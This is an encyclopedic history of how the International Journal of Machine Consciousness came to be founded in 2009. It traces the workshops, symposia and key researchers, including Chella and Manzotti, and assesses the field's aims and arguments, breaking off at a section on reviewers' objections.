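# The founding of the International Journal of Machine Consciousness (2009)

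## What was machine consciousness research before it had a journal?

The *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* was a peer-reviewed journal about attempts to build or model consciousness in robots and computer systems. The publisher World Scientific launched it in June 2009, with Antonio Chella, a roboticist at the University of Palermo, as editor-in-chief. Many of its first authors had already been meeting at small workshops for years.

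### The vocabulary

People in the field, which some of them called artificial consciousness, used "consciousness" to mean two different things. Phenomenal consciousness is experience as it feels to the one who has it, such as the sting of a cut or the taste of chocolate. Philosophers call these individual felt qualities qualia. Functional consciousness is what consciousness does in an agent, such as directing attention, planning and controlling action, whether or not the agent feels anything.

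The philosopher David Chalmers framed this difference as two problems. The "easy" problem is how a system integrates information, reports its own states or focuses its attention. It is easy only in that researchers have some idea how to attack it. The hard problem is why any physical process should be accompanied by experience at all, and an engineer could solve the easy problem without having started on it.

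Researchers' ambitions differed accordingly. Torrance, in *Thin Phenomenality and Machine Consciousness*, adapted John Searle's division of artificial intelligence into weak and strong. Weak machine consciousness models consciousness in a machine, usually to understand natural consciousness better, while strong machine consciousness aims to build a conscious machine. Gamez (2008), in *Progress in machine consciousness*, a survey of the field, divided the weak kind into machines that copy the outward behaviour of conscious people, machines with mental abilities associated with consciousness (such as imagination or emotion), and machines whose internal organisation follows a theory of how human consciousness arises. He thought all three were relatively uncontroversial, since none requires a claim that the machine feels anything. He pointed out that a computer can model fear without being afraid,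 just as it can model the price of gold without containing any gold.

Builders borrowed most visibly from Bernard Baars's 1988 global workspace theory. In this theory, the mind consists of many specialised processes that run in parallel, mostly unconsciously. They compete for a place in a shared workspace, which broadcasts the winning content to all the other processes at once, and this broadcast makes the content conscious. That would explain why conscious thought comes one thing at a time, and why it helps with novel situations that no single specialised process can handle alone.

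A theory of this sort translates readily into a cognitive architecture, a general design for how the parts of a mind, such as perception, memory and action, fit together in a program or robot. The standard example is Stan Franklin's IDA, a program that assigned US Navy sailors to new postings. IDA consisted of many small pieces of code called codelets, some of which monitored for events that needed attention. When one found such an event, it formed a coalition with the codelets that held the relevant data, and the coalition competed for a "spotlight". IDA then broadcast the winner's contents to every other codelet, and some of these might select an action to deal with the event. According to Gamez, Franklin thought it unlikely that IDA felt anything, but did not entirely rule it out.

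### From Banbury to Hertfordshire

The community usually traces its start to "Can a machine be conscious?", a workshop held on 13–16 May 2001 at the Banbury Center on Long Island and sponsored by the Swartz Foundation, which funds neuroscience. The programme, on the Swartz Foundation's *Can a Machine Be Conscious?* (2001) page, lists speakers including Chalmers, Baars, Franklin, the neuroscientists Christof Koch, Giulio Tononi and Stanislas Dehaene, and the London engineer Igor Aleksander. The title of Franklin's talk ended with "We've got one running. How conscious is it? I don't know."

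About twenty people attended. At the end, Koch asked who would now answer yes to the question in the workshop's title, and all but one raised a hand. Owen Holland, a roboticist and one of the organisers, described the vote in his *Editorial Introduction* (2003) to the papers that followed, and took it as a sign that machine consciousness had become "a real possibility". The vote is weak evidence for that. Holland admitted that nobody had asked for a show of hands at the start, so it can't show that anyone changed their mind. Anyone who thinks people are physical systems can also easily answer yes. Harnad (2003) argued in *Can a machine be conscious?* that a machine is any causal physical system, so humans are machines, and machines can therefore be conscious. He added that nobody can ever be sure which other machines are conscious.

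The philosopher Eric Dietrich, who attended, remembered more doubt than the vote suggests. In *Banbury Bound, or Can a machine be conscious?*, he recalled that each day ended with the same problem. Whatever physical process a speaker proposed as the basis of consciousness, the audience could imagine a computer running it and feeling nothing. One talk described a program for a board game about camels and oases. The program did best when it concentrated its calculations on a limited part of the board, which its makers called an "awareness window". Dietrich considered the name an example of "hopeful naming", an old habit of AI researchers. Asked whether the computer was therefore conscious, the speaker, Demetri Psaltis, said not yet, because integration was still missing. Dietrich's own answer to the workshop's question was "You bet", but he added that no one could test for consciousness in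 a machine.

The papers came out in 2003 as a special double issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, and also as a book, *Machine Consciousness*, edited by Holland. The contents list at Ingenta Connect has ten papers besides his introduction, and only half of them have an author who spoke at Banbury, so the issue was already bringing in a wider group. In a *Book review* of the volume, one critic enjoyed the philosophy but found that none of the robotics projects had many real results yet.

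At Banbury, Holland and his colleague R. M. Goodman had proposed that a robot's model of the world would at some point split into a model of the world and a model of the robot itself. In an abstract on the Swartz Foundation's *(Autonomous robots) + (Dynamic environment) + (Intelligent control) = Consciousness?* page, they speculated that the self-model would turn out to be conscious. They then built something much simpler, in which a simulated Khepera, a small wheeled robot, followed walls and avoided obstacles while a clustering program reduced its sensor readings and motor commands to a few recurring combinations. Plotting these in order produced a map of the robot's surroundings. The stored model was good enough to steer by, and it could handle incomplete data and detect anomalies. Holland and Goodman did not call it conscious. The idea still attracted funding. In 2004 a British research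 council gave Holland about £500,000 to investigate robot consciousness, according to Aleksander's conference tutorial *Models Consciousness* (2004).

Meetings followed in Skövde, Memphis, Birmingham, Turin and Antwerp between 2001 and 2004, though Aleksander dates the Memphis meeting to 2003 and Gamez to 2002. After the Birmingham meeting, people spoke of an "engineering" approach. On this approach, a builder succeeds once a machine does the kinds of things that require consciousness when a human does them, and leaves to others the question of whether the machine "really" feels.

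The second was an interest in imagination as a mechanism. A robot learns to predict what its sensors will register after a given movement. It then treats each prediction as real input and predicts again, running through a whole course of action without moving. Tom Ziemke and colleagues tried this on a simulated Khepera robot by cutting off its sensors and feeding it its own predictions. The "blindfolded" robot behaved much as it had with its sensors working, although the activity inside its network looked very different.

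Sceptics also spoke at these events. In an abstract for the 2004 Brain Inspired Cognitive Systems conference, on the University of Stirling's *Brain Inspired Cognitive Systems 2004* (2004) pages, one speaker attacked the assumption that running the right program could be enough for experience. Suppose that a program is conscious while working on a particular input. The speaker undertook to show that everything, including grass, rocks and toadstools, implements that same run of the program and so must have experiences too. The argument applies to strong machine consciousness of the purely computational kind, and doesn't affect roboticists who only want a machine that plans better.

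By April 2005 there was enough work for a two-day symposium at the University of Hertfordshire, part of the annual convention of AISB, the British society for artificial intelligence. Ron Chrisley, Rob Clowes and Steve Torrance chaired it. In their overview, Chrisley, Clowes and Torrance, in *Next-generation approaches to machine consciousness*, picked out eight areas of consciousness research as the most likely to help:

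- imagination, in the predictive sense above
- emotion, as a way for a machine to value outcomes
- development, including how a robot might come to tell itself apart from the world
- enactive approaches, on which perceiving is a skill of acting in the world, with less weight on pictures inside the head
- heterophenomenology, Daniel Dennett's method of treating people's reports of experience as data without assuming they are right
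- synthetic phenomenology, the attempt to describe what an artificial system's states would be like, or represent, from its own point of view
- second-person approaches and neurophenomenology, which rely on empathy and on trained subjects' accounts of their experience
- ethical and legal issues.

The list is broad for a meeting of fourteen papers. It includes both robot design and jurisprudence, and several items are more about how to study experience than how to build anything. The organisers were nonetheless confident about what would count as success. They listed features such as autonomy, emotion, attention and a belief that one is conscious, and said that a robot with all of them would satisfy most of the field, even if philosophical doubts remained. They added that living with such machines might change the concept of consciousness until those doubts no longer made sense.

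Torrance argued against this in his own symposium paper. He thought that enthusiasts and critics alike pictured feeling as an extra layer, like the shine on a patent leather shoe, that we can imagine removing. Critics say that machines lack this layer, while enthusiasts reply that it doesn't exist or that enough information processing will produce it. If experience is closely tied to being a living body, both sides have the wrong picture of it, and strong machine consciousness is much further off than its supporters think.

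The contents list in AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness* (2005) also includes a paper by Chella, Marcello Frixione and Salvatore Gaglio on Cicerobot, a robot guide for the archaeological museum in Agrigento, Sicily. Cicerobot carried a 3D simulation of its surroundings. Whenever it moved, it sent a copy of the motor command to the simulator, which predicted the next camera image. The robot compared that prediction with the real image and used the differences to correct the simulation. It could also run the simulation ahead of time to test plans.

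### Agrigento and the book

Seven months later, on 23–24 November 2005, Chella and Riccardo Manzotti, an Italian theorist of consciousness, held a workshop of their own in Agrigento. In the announcement, Conscious Robots' *International Workshop on Artificial Consciousness 2005*, they argued that the showpiece robots of the day, Honda's ASIMO and Sony's QRIO, moved impressively but perceived and understood far less well. To deal with people in ordinary, uncontrolled surroundings, robots would need a better awareness of the objects, events and agents around them, and therefore "some form of 'artificial consciousness'".

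The last step is the weak one, because a robot's need to notice relevant things doesn't show that it needs consciousness in any sense beyond good perception and attention. Reviewers later made the same point about Chella's own chapter. The announcement was more careful about the hard problem. It separated the problem of what phenomenal consciousness is from the problem of how consciousness helps control and plan behaviour, acknowledged that nobody knew whether one could be solved without the other, and placed the field's main effort on control.

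Chella and Manzotti published extended versions of the papers in 2007 as *Artificial Consciousness*, with Imprint Academic. In a review also titled *Artificial Consciousness*, Barber describes the book's three parts, which introduce the field, present possible architectures, and discuss fundamental issues. In *Assessing Artificial Consciousness*, Aleksander, Awret and colleagues (2008) review each of the fifteen papers in turn.

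The middle part comes closest to the announcement. Chella presented Cicerobot's loop of expectation and correction as "conscious perception". Ricardo Sanz and his Madrid colleagues argued, in what they called a business case, that the software running large technical systems was becoming too complex to design by traditional methods, so controllers would have to be conscious. Holland's group described CRONOS, a robot modelled on human anatomy, and SIMNOS, a simulation of the robot and its surroundings meant to serve as the robot's inner model. Gaglio looked for a way to give a robot's symbols meaning from within, and Maurizio Cardaci and colleagues built a robot whose "mood" depended on how well results matched its expectations.

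Other researchers kept returning to the hard problem. John Taylor proposed that when the brain shifts attention, it also produces an advance copy of what it is about to attend to, and that this signal makes an experience feel like one's own. Aleksander and Helen Morton asked what a machine would need in order to represent how things seem to it. Manzotti went furthest, with an externalism that identifies experience with processes extending beyond the brain into the world. Experience then needs no special inner domain, and he wrote that the traditional problems of phenomenal consciousness vanish as a result.

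Two contributors gave reasons for doubt. Ziemke pointed out that an organism builds and maintains itself while a robot's parts come from elsewhere, and he traced the self to that difference. Peter Farleigh imagined a brain with every link between neurons cut and replaced by outside stimulators, timed to reproduce the normal firing exactly, and asked whether its owner would still have the same experiences. He found problems with both answers, and so with the idea that only the pattern of causes matters. The rest of the book included Vincenzo Tagliasco's plea to let engineers get on with building, a quantum account of the brain, and Piero Morasso's paper on touch.

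Aleksander, Taylor, Chella, Manzotti, Sanz and Sanz's co-author Ignacio López all later wrote for the journal's first issue, according to the contents list in Conscious Robots' *First Issue of the IJMC* (2009). After a 2007 symposium of the American AI association near Washington, several of them met again at Nokia's research centre in Helsinki in August 2008. The programme in Conscious Robots' *Nokia Workshop on Machine Consciousness 2008* (2008) shows that Aleksander gave the introductory speech and Manzotti chaired the session in which Chella, evidently influenced by Manzotti's philosophy, presented "an externalist outlook of a robot architecture".

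### Where the papers went

Two months after Helsinki, Conscious Robots' *International Journal of Machine Consciousness (IJMC)* (2008) announced the new journal and described research as "scattered throughout many diverse and often unrelated journals". Gamez's reference list provides a way to check this claim.

The complaint holds up well for technical work. Murray Shanahan published his global workspace models in *Consciousness and Cognition*, a psychology journal. Franklin wrote about his software agents in *Neural Network World*, and Włodzisław Duch published a design for a conscious computer in the *Journal of Mind and Behavior*. Dehaene's simulations of a workspace in the brain appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where few roboticists would have found them by browsing. Much of the rest appeared in conference volumes. Work on Cicerobot was in the proceedings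 of meetings at Hertfordshire and on Lesbos, and Alexei Samsonovich and Kenneth De Jong described a self-aware architecture in a technical report from an AI workshop. Even the record of meetings was incomplete. Gamez lists ten between 2001 and 2008, but not the one at Agrigento.

The more philosophical work came close to having a regular publisher in Imprint Academic, which published the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, Holland's 2003 collection, the Agrigento book, and monographs by Aleksander and by the Nokia engineer Pentti Haikonen. But the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* covered every kind of consciousness, with special issues on machines in 2003 and 2007. Chrisley, Clowes and Torrance, who edited the 2007 issue, had planned to include the collective review of *Artificial Consciousness*, but the other contributions ran longer than expected, and the review did not appear until 2008.

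## Who founded the journal, and what part did the 2007 AAAI symposium play?

Chella is the only person named in the announcement of the new journal. But he had run the Agrigento workshop and edited its book with Manzotti, and in November 2007 the two chaired a larger meeting, the AAAI symposium near Washington. Manzotti is therefore the obvious candidate for a second founder, and the symposium is the obvious candidate for the journal's starting point, though the evidence for both is mostly indirect.

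### Two engineers

Chella worked on robot vision before he turned to machine consciousness. According to Conscious Robots' *Antonio Chella* (2008), he studied electronic engineering at Palermo, took a doctorate in 1993 with a thesis on neural networks for robot vision, and became a professor of robotics there in 2001. One problem he worked on was how to connect a robot's sensor data to the words it uses. In *CiceRobot*, Chella, Liotta and Macaluso (2007) did this for their robot museum guide with "conceptual spaces", which represent a thing as a point along dimensions such as size or colour, so that similar things lie close together.

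Manzotti also trained as an engineer. His *CV* lists a degree in electronic engineering and a doctorate in robotics, both from Genoa. In 2002 he won an Italian government grant for an experiment to measure conscious behaviour in a robot. In 2004 he added a philosophy degree and became an assistant professor of psychology at IULM University in Milan, though his chair in philosophy came much later. By early 2007 he was lecturing on externalism in Rome and Zurich.

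### The case to AI researchers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an American society, holds a series of small symposia each autumn. AAAI lists seven for 9–11 November 2007, all at a hotel in Arlington, Virginia. Chella and Manzotti's was called "AI and Consciousness: Theoretical Foundations and Current Approaches". Others covered more ordinary topics, such as natural language processing and predicting equipment failure.

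The plan, on the Conscious Robots page *Consciousness and AI. AAAI Symposium. 2007*, set aside the first day for theory and the second for implemented systems. One topic for the first day was how machine consciousness was "more than just a re-packaging of work already being done in AI", so the two chairs evidently expected some resistance. The last half-day was mainly for an open discussion of where the participants agreed and disagreed, and of how the field related to traditional AI.

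The symposium's web page, *AI and Consciousness*, first gave AI researchers the argument from Agrigento, that robots working among people would need some form of artificial consciousness. It then argued from evolution that, because most mammals seem to be conscious in some way, the kind of cognitive architecture responsible for consciousness probably gives them an advantage. Many researchers thought the advantage lay in autonomy, resilience and general problem-solving.

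This is of limited use to an engineer. An architecture could be well worth copying even if the consciousness that comes with it contributes nothing to how well it performs, just as the noise of a beating heart pumps no blood. The page also quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who wrote in 1991 that some machines were already potentially more conscious than people, but that this would not automatically make them much more intelligent, because having access to data is different from knowing how to use it. If he was right, making a robot more conscious is not a reliable way to make it more intelligent.

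The chairs divided the field into four overlapping areas. The first was embodiment, the view that a robot's body gives its symbols meaning and gives its experience a single owner. The second was simulation and depiction, which covered mental imagery, attention and working memory. The third was externalism, Manzotti's own area. The fourth was control theory, where Ricardo Sanz and others treated consciousness as an extended control loop for very complex systems.

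The plan was for about ten contributed talks. The dblp page for *AAAI Fall Symposium 2007* lists 23 papers in addition to the chairs' introduction and two invited talks.

### What the invited speakers said

Giulio Tononi, who had also spoken at Banbury, presented work with David Balduzzi on measuring consciousness. Tononi's integrated information theory, first proposed in 2004, identifies consciousness with a certain kind of information and measures it with a quantity called phi. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory requires the physical parts of a system to be integrated, and functional integration is not enough. On this theory, software could reproduce every function of a conscious mind without making the computer running it conscious.

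Aaron Sloman, of the University of Birmingham, thought the subject was badly posed. He later published a slightly revised version of his symposium paper as *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*. One of his examples is a sleepwalker who gets dressed, opens a door and walks downstairs, and so must have seen the clothes, the handle and the stairs. Most people would say that seeing things requires consciousness, but also that a sleepwalker is asleep and therefore unconscious. Sloman concluded that there is no single thing called consciousness to explain or build. He wanted researchers to list everything that human and animal minds can do and build working models of those abilities. He thought that once they had explained all of those abilities, there would be nothing left to explain about consciousness.

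Sloman did have a use for the concept of qualia. Suppose a machine monitors its own perceptual processing and develops its own categories for what it finds there. The meaning of those categories would depend on the machine's internal states, so it could not fully share them with anyone else. He thought this accounted for some of what philosophers find puzzling about qualia.

His proposed test builds on this by requiring a designer to produce a single design, using only features that are useful for other reasons, from which robots can develop different philosophies. Some would come to believe in qualia, as Chalmers does, and others would dismiss them as nonsense, as Dennett does. The test is clever because both sides already agree that the dispute exists and needs explaining. Passing it would not settle the dispute, because Chalmers could accept a complete account of why people talk about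 qualia and still ask why people have experiences at all. Sloman suspected that this question makes no more sense than asking how fast the whole universe is moving to the left.

### The contributed papers

The 23 papers included a mirror test for machines, a proposal to use the internet as a source of knowledge about human conscious behaviour, and Manzotti and Tagliasco's externalist framework. In another, Irene Macaluso and Chella set out to find what Cicerobot's loop of expectation and correction, which they called "perceptual awareness", added to the robot's work as a guide. The chairs' argument needed this kind of evidence, but even a clear improvement would show only that it is useful to compare predictions with camera images, which an engineer can do without mentioning consciousness.

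Stan Franklin's group in Memphis brought the most complete architecture. Franklin, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2007), in *LIDA*, extended IDA, the program that assigned sailors to postings, by adding several kinds of learning. LIDA works in a repeating cycle of nine steps:

1. It interprets incoming stimuli.
2. It stores the result in working memory.
3. It retrieves related memories.
4. Coalitions of codelets compete for attention.
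5. The winner's contents go out to the whole system.
6. Possible actions that fit those contents respond.
7. The contents, including feelings and emotions, raise the priority of some of these actions.
8. The system selects one.
9. It acts, and a codelet watches for any failure of the expected result.

Franklin and his colleagues suspected that people go through a cycle like this five to ten times a second.

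LIDA learns at the fifth step, when the broadcast updates its memories of objects, events and skills. In support, Franklin and colleagues cited a 1973 experiment in which people consciously viewed 10,000 pictures for five seconds each and then recognized them with 96% accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that people remember what they consciously see, but not that a broadcast inside a program resembles conscious seeing. The group called the module "functional consciousness" and linked the broadcast to phenomenal consciousness only as a hypothesis about humans.

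Germund Hesslow and Dan-Anders Jirenhed, of Lund University, made a much bolder claim about a much simpler machine, a small robot that could simulate perception, as the "blindfolded" Khepera did when it steered by its own predictions. Hesslow's theory is that people have an inner world because their brains can simulate behaviour and perception in this way. At the symposium, he and Jirenhed argued that the robot, or an extended version that used no new basic principle, had an inner world and subjective experience in the same sense as humans. In a companion article, *The inner world of a simple robot* (2007), they argued more cautiously that there was a *prima facie* case for the inner world.

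The cautious version is easier to defend, because the robot's predictions do stand in for its sensors, and "inner world" can reasonably mean that. Claiming that the robot has subjective experience goes further. One internal state causes the next in a great many machines, so this claim requires a reason why this particular chain of causes should feel like something.

Harnad and Scherzer (2007), in *First, Scale Up to the Robotic Turing Test, Then Worry About Feeling*, thought that no such reason would ever be found. They equated consciousness with feeling, and argued that feeling can't cause anything unless it has a telekinetic power of its own, which all the evidence contradicts. In their view, science therefore cannot explain how or why people feel. It can explain what people are able to do, and building a robot with all the same abilities would show that it has. They advised researchers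 to aim for this "robotic Turing Test" and to leave consciousness out of their explanations.

If they were right, feeling could never make a robot work better, and half of the field's programme would fail. The argument assumes that feeling is something additional to the physical processes that move the body. Manzotti identified experience with physical processes, so he could reply that it causes whatever those processes cause. The argument was even less of a problem for researchers who meant only functional consciousness, since attention and planning affect behaviour.

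The chairs were pleased with the symposium. In *AAAI Fall Symposium reports*, Ball, Arney and colleagues (2008), who included Chella and Manzotti, described an almost general consensus that consciousness could inspire more adaptive, robust and autonomous AI systems. There was less agreement than this suggests, since one of the two invited speakers had called the concept worthless for science, and Harnad and Scherzer wanted it left out of the explanations. The report also described the symposium as the first official place where scholars from different fields had discussed consciousness in a traditional AI setting. This overlooks the 2005 Hertfordshire symposium, which was part of the British AI society's convention.

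### Helsinki, August 2008

Nine people with papers in the Arlington volume were on the programme of the Nokia workshop in Helsinki on 21–22 August 2008. Pentti Haikonen, who had written the paper on the mirror test, organised the workshop. The programme on Conscious Robots has five sessions, covering models of consciousness, architectures, imagination, qualia and miscellaneous topics from neuron microchips to silent speech recognition. Some of the talks were about feeling. Uma Ramamurthy, one of LIDA's developers, asked whether a robot controlled by LIDA might be phenomenally conscious, and Hesslow asked whether machines can have qualia.

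Two participants wrote about the workshop afterwards. One was Raúl Arrabales, a researcher at Carlos III University in Madrid who had been in the field for two years and had helped organise the workshop. He published an enthusiastic summary on Conscious Robots. He admired the small community for being willing to question its own principles, which he thought most AI researchers had forgotten how to do. He thought the philosophy was still controversial but functional approaches were "becoming a reality", and he expected remarkable results soon.

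Ben Goertzel, who ran the AI company Novamente, was less impressed. In *Machine Consciousness (report from the Nokia Workshop)* (2008), he was glad that a large industrial laboratory took the subject seriously, but noted that Nokia did not seem to have put much money into it. He found nothing really new in the philosophy. Some participants felt that essentially any machine with a working loop of perception, action and control was conscious, while others thought it also needed a higher level of self-reflection.

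This disagreement strongly affects how to judge the field's progress. A wall-following robot has that kind of loop, so on the first view the field had succeeded years earlier, perhaps without trying. On the second view, it still had to build a machine that could reflect on itself. Many participants thought a very simple system could do this with the right architecture, but Goertzel expected it to take a lot of knowledge and experience.

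Goertzel's own position was more unconventional than either. He was the only vocal panpsychist there, and thought everything, including rocks, is conscious to some degree. He complained that discussions of consciousness get stuck on basic disagreements and rarely reach detailed questions about particular AI systems. A journal might help with that, because authors can work through a detailed question on paper without first persuading everyone in the room. But neither Goertzel nor Arrabales mentioned plans for one.

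### The announcement and the founders

The public announcement appeared on Conscious Robots on 27 October 2008, nearly eight months before the first issue. That issue opened with an editorial, which the encyclopedia entry *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness* credits to Chella alone.

Later descriptions differ on whether Chella had a cofounder. The biography for a course he taught at AAAI's 2010 conference, in Conscious Robots' *AAAI Tutorial on Machine Consciousness*, calls him "cofounder and editor-in-chief" without naming any other founder. The University of Palermo's *Professor Antonio Chella* (2025) calls him "the founder". The earlier description probably deserves more weight, because it dates from a year after the launch and people seldom call themselves cofounders of something they founded alone. The university also had good reason to simplify its profile.

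Manzotti is a good candidate for co-founder. Besides his part in the workshop, the book and the symposium, he wrote a manifesto with Chella for the first issue. His CV doesn't mention founding the journal, however. It lists him as an associate editor in 2013 (of the "International Journal of Artificial Consciousness", evidently a slip for this one) and as executive editor of its successor from 2019. The omission counts for less against him because the CV also leaves out the Arlington symposium, which he certainly co-chaired. He may have co-founded the journal, but this is only a reasonable guess.

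World Scientific's *Editorial Board* page for the renamed journal lists Manzotti and Haikonen as ordinary board members, and Sanz, Chrisley and Piotr Boltuc as members of the advisory board. All five had papers at the Arlington symposium. The page shows that they stayed with the journal for a long time, but not who served on its first board in 2009.

The only direct link a participant states between the symposium and the journal is in a footnote by Sloman, who wrote that his 2010 article in the journal was a revision of his Arlington paper. Chella's 2010 biography mentions the symposium and the journal in consecutive sentences but doesn't say that one led to the other. Any other connection is inferred from the order of events, the people involved and the wording of the announcement.

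The best evidence is the shared wording. The symposium's stated goal was to examine the "theoretical foundations" of artificial consciousness and to analyse "current approaches", and the announcement describes the journal's two tasks in nearly the same words. It also repeats, almost unchanged, a list of three reasons for pursuing machine consciousness from the symposium's web page. Whoever wrote the announcement almost certainly had the symposium's text in front of them. But that page credits the three reasons to a paper that Sanz gave at Agrigento in 2005, so at least some of the journal's programme predated the symposium.

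## What was the journal founded to do?

According to Conscious Robots' October 2008 announcement, *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, the journal was meant to gather research scattered across unrelated journals and give authors a place to compare and evaluate their work. Every issue would mix provocative theories with testable models. The announcement also lists three reasons for pursuing machine consciousness: to build machines that resemble people, to understand what consciousness is, and to design more efficient control systems.

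### What the aims ask of a paper

To belong in a journal that gathers scattered research, a paper only has to be on the subject. Here the subject was the intersection of technical disciplines such as robotics, theoretical ones such as philosophy and logic, and empirical ones such as psychology, with most of the emphasis on work with robots and other information-processing machines. Printing such papers together makes them easier to find, but it doesn't give them a common goal. Gamez had written in his survey that machine consciousness was not a unified field and had no clearly defined goals.

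Comparison is harder, because authors first have to agree on what they are measuring. Two roboticists can easily compare how often their robots hit a wall, but two authors could agree on every fact about the performance of LIDA, the Memphis group's architecture, and still disagree about whether it is a step towards a conscious machine. An author who accepts Baars's theory would see LIDA's broadcast as the kind of process that makes a content conscious, while one who accepts Tononi's would say that software can't make a computer conscious however well it works.

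The stated reason for mixing theories with models was that the topic was "still highly controversial". A testable model has to predict something that could turn out false. Cicerobot's simulator, for example, could predict the wrong camera image. A provocative theory, such as Manzotti's view that experience extends beyond the brain, can be worth printing without such a test. But the most provocative theories were about what a machine might feel, and testing a robot only shows what it does, so a robot could pass every test in an issue without supporting or damaging any of the theories printed beside it.

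The three reasons for pursuing the field also conflict. John Taylor meant his model of attention to explain, among other things, the attentional blink, in which people who spot one target in a rapid stream of images often miss another that appears within about half a second. Making the same mistake is a success for a model meant to explain the human mind, but a fault in a control system.

Building human-like robots and building better controllers also conflict over goals. Chella and Manzotti (2011), in *Artificial Consciousness*, a chapter in their book of the same title, suspected a strong link between being conscious and developing new goals, as teenagers do all the time. Sanz, López and colleagues (2007), in *Principles for consciousness in integrated cognitive control*, wrote that an artificial system's task always comes from its owner. The owner of a chemical plant is unlikely to want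 a controller that develops new goals.

Sanz and his colleagues made the most detailed case that consciousness improves control. A thermostat measures how far the temperature is from its target and corrects the difference. Controllers like this are robust, but they act only after an error has occurred. Preventing the error requires a model that predicts what will happen. Models are never perfect, so engineers usually combine prediction with correction. Sanz and his colleagues then argued that a controller performs best with a single model covering its task, its surroundings and itself. They concluded that evolution would push animals towards consciousness, and that competition between product lines would do the same for machines.

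This is a good argument for building controllers that model themselves. It applies to consciousness only because Sanz and colleagues interpret consciousness in terms of how controllers work, and it doesn't require the controller to feel anything. In the 2008 collective review of Chella and Manzotti's book, Aleksander and colleagues pointed out a related problem with the Madrid group's chapter. Its diagram of a conscious controller, with sensors, effectors and a knowledge base connected in a loop, almost exactly matched a standard AI agent that Nils Nilsson had described in 1991 without calling it conscious. Sanz (2012) later made the claim conditional, saying that conscious machines could be expected to do more if consciousness has a function in animals.

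### A second journal, announced the same day

Springer launched an obvious alternative, *Cognitive Computation*, at almost the same time. Conscious Robots announced both journals on 27 October 2008, and the first issue of Springer's is dated March 2009, three months before Chella's. The editor of *Cognitive Computation* was Amir Hussain of the University of Stirling, but several senior positions went to people from the machine consciousness community. Aleksander was honorary editor, and Taylor chaired the advisory board, which also included Haikonen. Ziemke and Anil Seth, a consciousness researcher at the University of Sussex, were on the editorial board.

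All five wrote for the first issue of *Cognitive Computation*, which consisted of ten invited papers by board members. According to Hussain (2009), Aleksander wrote a guide to machine consciousness for people who wanted to contribute to it; Seth reviewed how computer models could help to explain consciousness, whereas neuroscientists had mostly found brain activity that correlates with it; and Haikonen argued that traditional AI programs understand nothing because they don't work with meanings. In June, Aleksander, Taylor and Seth also had papers in the first issue of Chella's journal, so some of its best-known authors already had somewhere else to publish.

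*Cognitive Computation* had a much wider scope, however. According to Conscious Robots' *Cognitive Computation*, it covered biologically inspired computational accounts of "all aspects of natural and artificial cognitive systems", and consciousness came last in a list of topics that began with perception and action. dblp's *Cognitive Computation, Volume 1* lists 17 papers in the three remaining issues of 2009, on subjects such as robot navigation, emotional speech and biometric recognition. None had "consciousness" in its title, though one discussed panpsychism.

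The case for a specialised journal was therefore reasonable but not overwhelming. Papers on computational models of attention or self-modelling controllers would have fitted *Cognitive Computation*, which listed control theory among its subjects, and philosophers could publish in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. But neither journal was likely to print both robot architectures and arguments about the hard problem in every issue. The promised mixture of theories and models was therefore a better reason for a new journal than the scattering of papers, which a good bibliography could have partly remedied.

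### The manifesto

The editor made his own case for the field in the first issue, in "Machine Consciousness: A Manifesto for Robotics" (Chella and Manzotti, 2009). Its published abstract presents machine consciousness as a new approach to problems that AI and robotics had not solved satisfactorily. A slightly different abstract in Manzotti's university repository also mentions the field's "main drawbacks". The manifesto's full text is under restricted access at Palermo, but Chella and Manzotti's 2011 chapter covers the same themes at length and cites the manifesto for some of them.

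Chella and Manzotti begin the chapter with two failures of existing research. Artificial agents were still far behind animals in autonomy, resilience, motivation and grasp of meaning, and the theories behind those agents had not explained the human mind either. One example is a search engine that stores the word "Obama" with tags such as "president" and "USA". The tags are only more strings of characters, so the search engine doesn't know who Obama is, though it may look as if it does. They suspected that the missing ingredient was consciousness, or something closely connected to it.

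They then returned to the evolutionary argument they had made for the symposium, adding that consciousness uses resources and so must bring some advantage. They pointed out that people perform most repetitive skills better without consciousness, so its role might be to hold different mental processes together in pursuit of a common goal. If natural selection produced this advantage through feeling, engineers should not expect to find an easier way to get it. They asked whether we could "really hope to be smarter than natural selection" by avoiding the question of phenomenal consciousness.

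If Chella and Manzotti were right, the journal's purposes would fit together after all, because any controller with all the advantages of a conscious one would also feel something. They therefore suspected that the distinction between weak and strong machine consciousness was "fictitious". But the argument has two weaknesses. Feeling could be a by-product that requires nothing extra, like the noise of a beating heart. Engineers also often get the benefits of an evolved solution by other means, as they did with aircraft that fly without feathers or flapping wings.

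Chella and Manzotti then questioned whether consciousness is inside the agent at all. Their keywords for the manifesto include embodiment, situatedness and externalism, which the chapter treats as increasingly strong versions of the idea that a mind depends on its surroundings.

Embodiment is the idea that the body does part of the cognitive work. The shape of a leg, for example, can simplify the calculations for walking. Chella and Manzotti thought embodiment worked well for walking and grasping, but doubted that it would help much with higher abilities. Situatedness is the further idea that knowledge is part of activity in a particular physical, social and cultural setting. They thought it was sometimes just embodiment with greater emphasis.

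Externalism goes further and includes the surroundings in the mind. A moderate version applies only to cognition, so a person may think with the help of things outside the body, but experience stays inside. The stronger version, which Manzotti held, applies to experience as well.

Most neuroscientists disagree, and the chapter states their position fairly. A muscle needs gravity and exercise to develop, but can then produce force by itself. In the same way, a brain may need a world to grow up in and yet be able to produce experience alone once it is mature. Chella and Manzotti replied that no experiment had ever shown the brain to be sufficient. That is true in the sense that nobody has studied a mature brain that has never had contact with a world. But the lack of such a study doesn't support externalism either, and vivid dreams in a dark, quiet room at least seem to favour the neuroscientists.

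The authors acknowledged that an implementable model of consciousness was "still to be conceived". They thought some unknown physical constraint might prevent any machine without DNA and an evolutionary history from being conscious. Consciousness might also depend on a particular physical process, in which case a machine with the right functions could still lack it, just as simulated water is not wet. They had no answer to the hard problem, and thought that solving it might take a new theory of physical reality as well as a new kind of machine.

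They went ahead anyway because they thought engineers don't always need a finished theory. Evolution produced conscious animals without one, and attempts to model experience in robots might "unwittingly" help people to understand it. This is a sensible defence of experimenting, but it leaves open how anyone would recognise success, which wasn't necessary for evolution to work.

### The reviewers' objections

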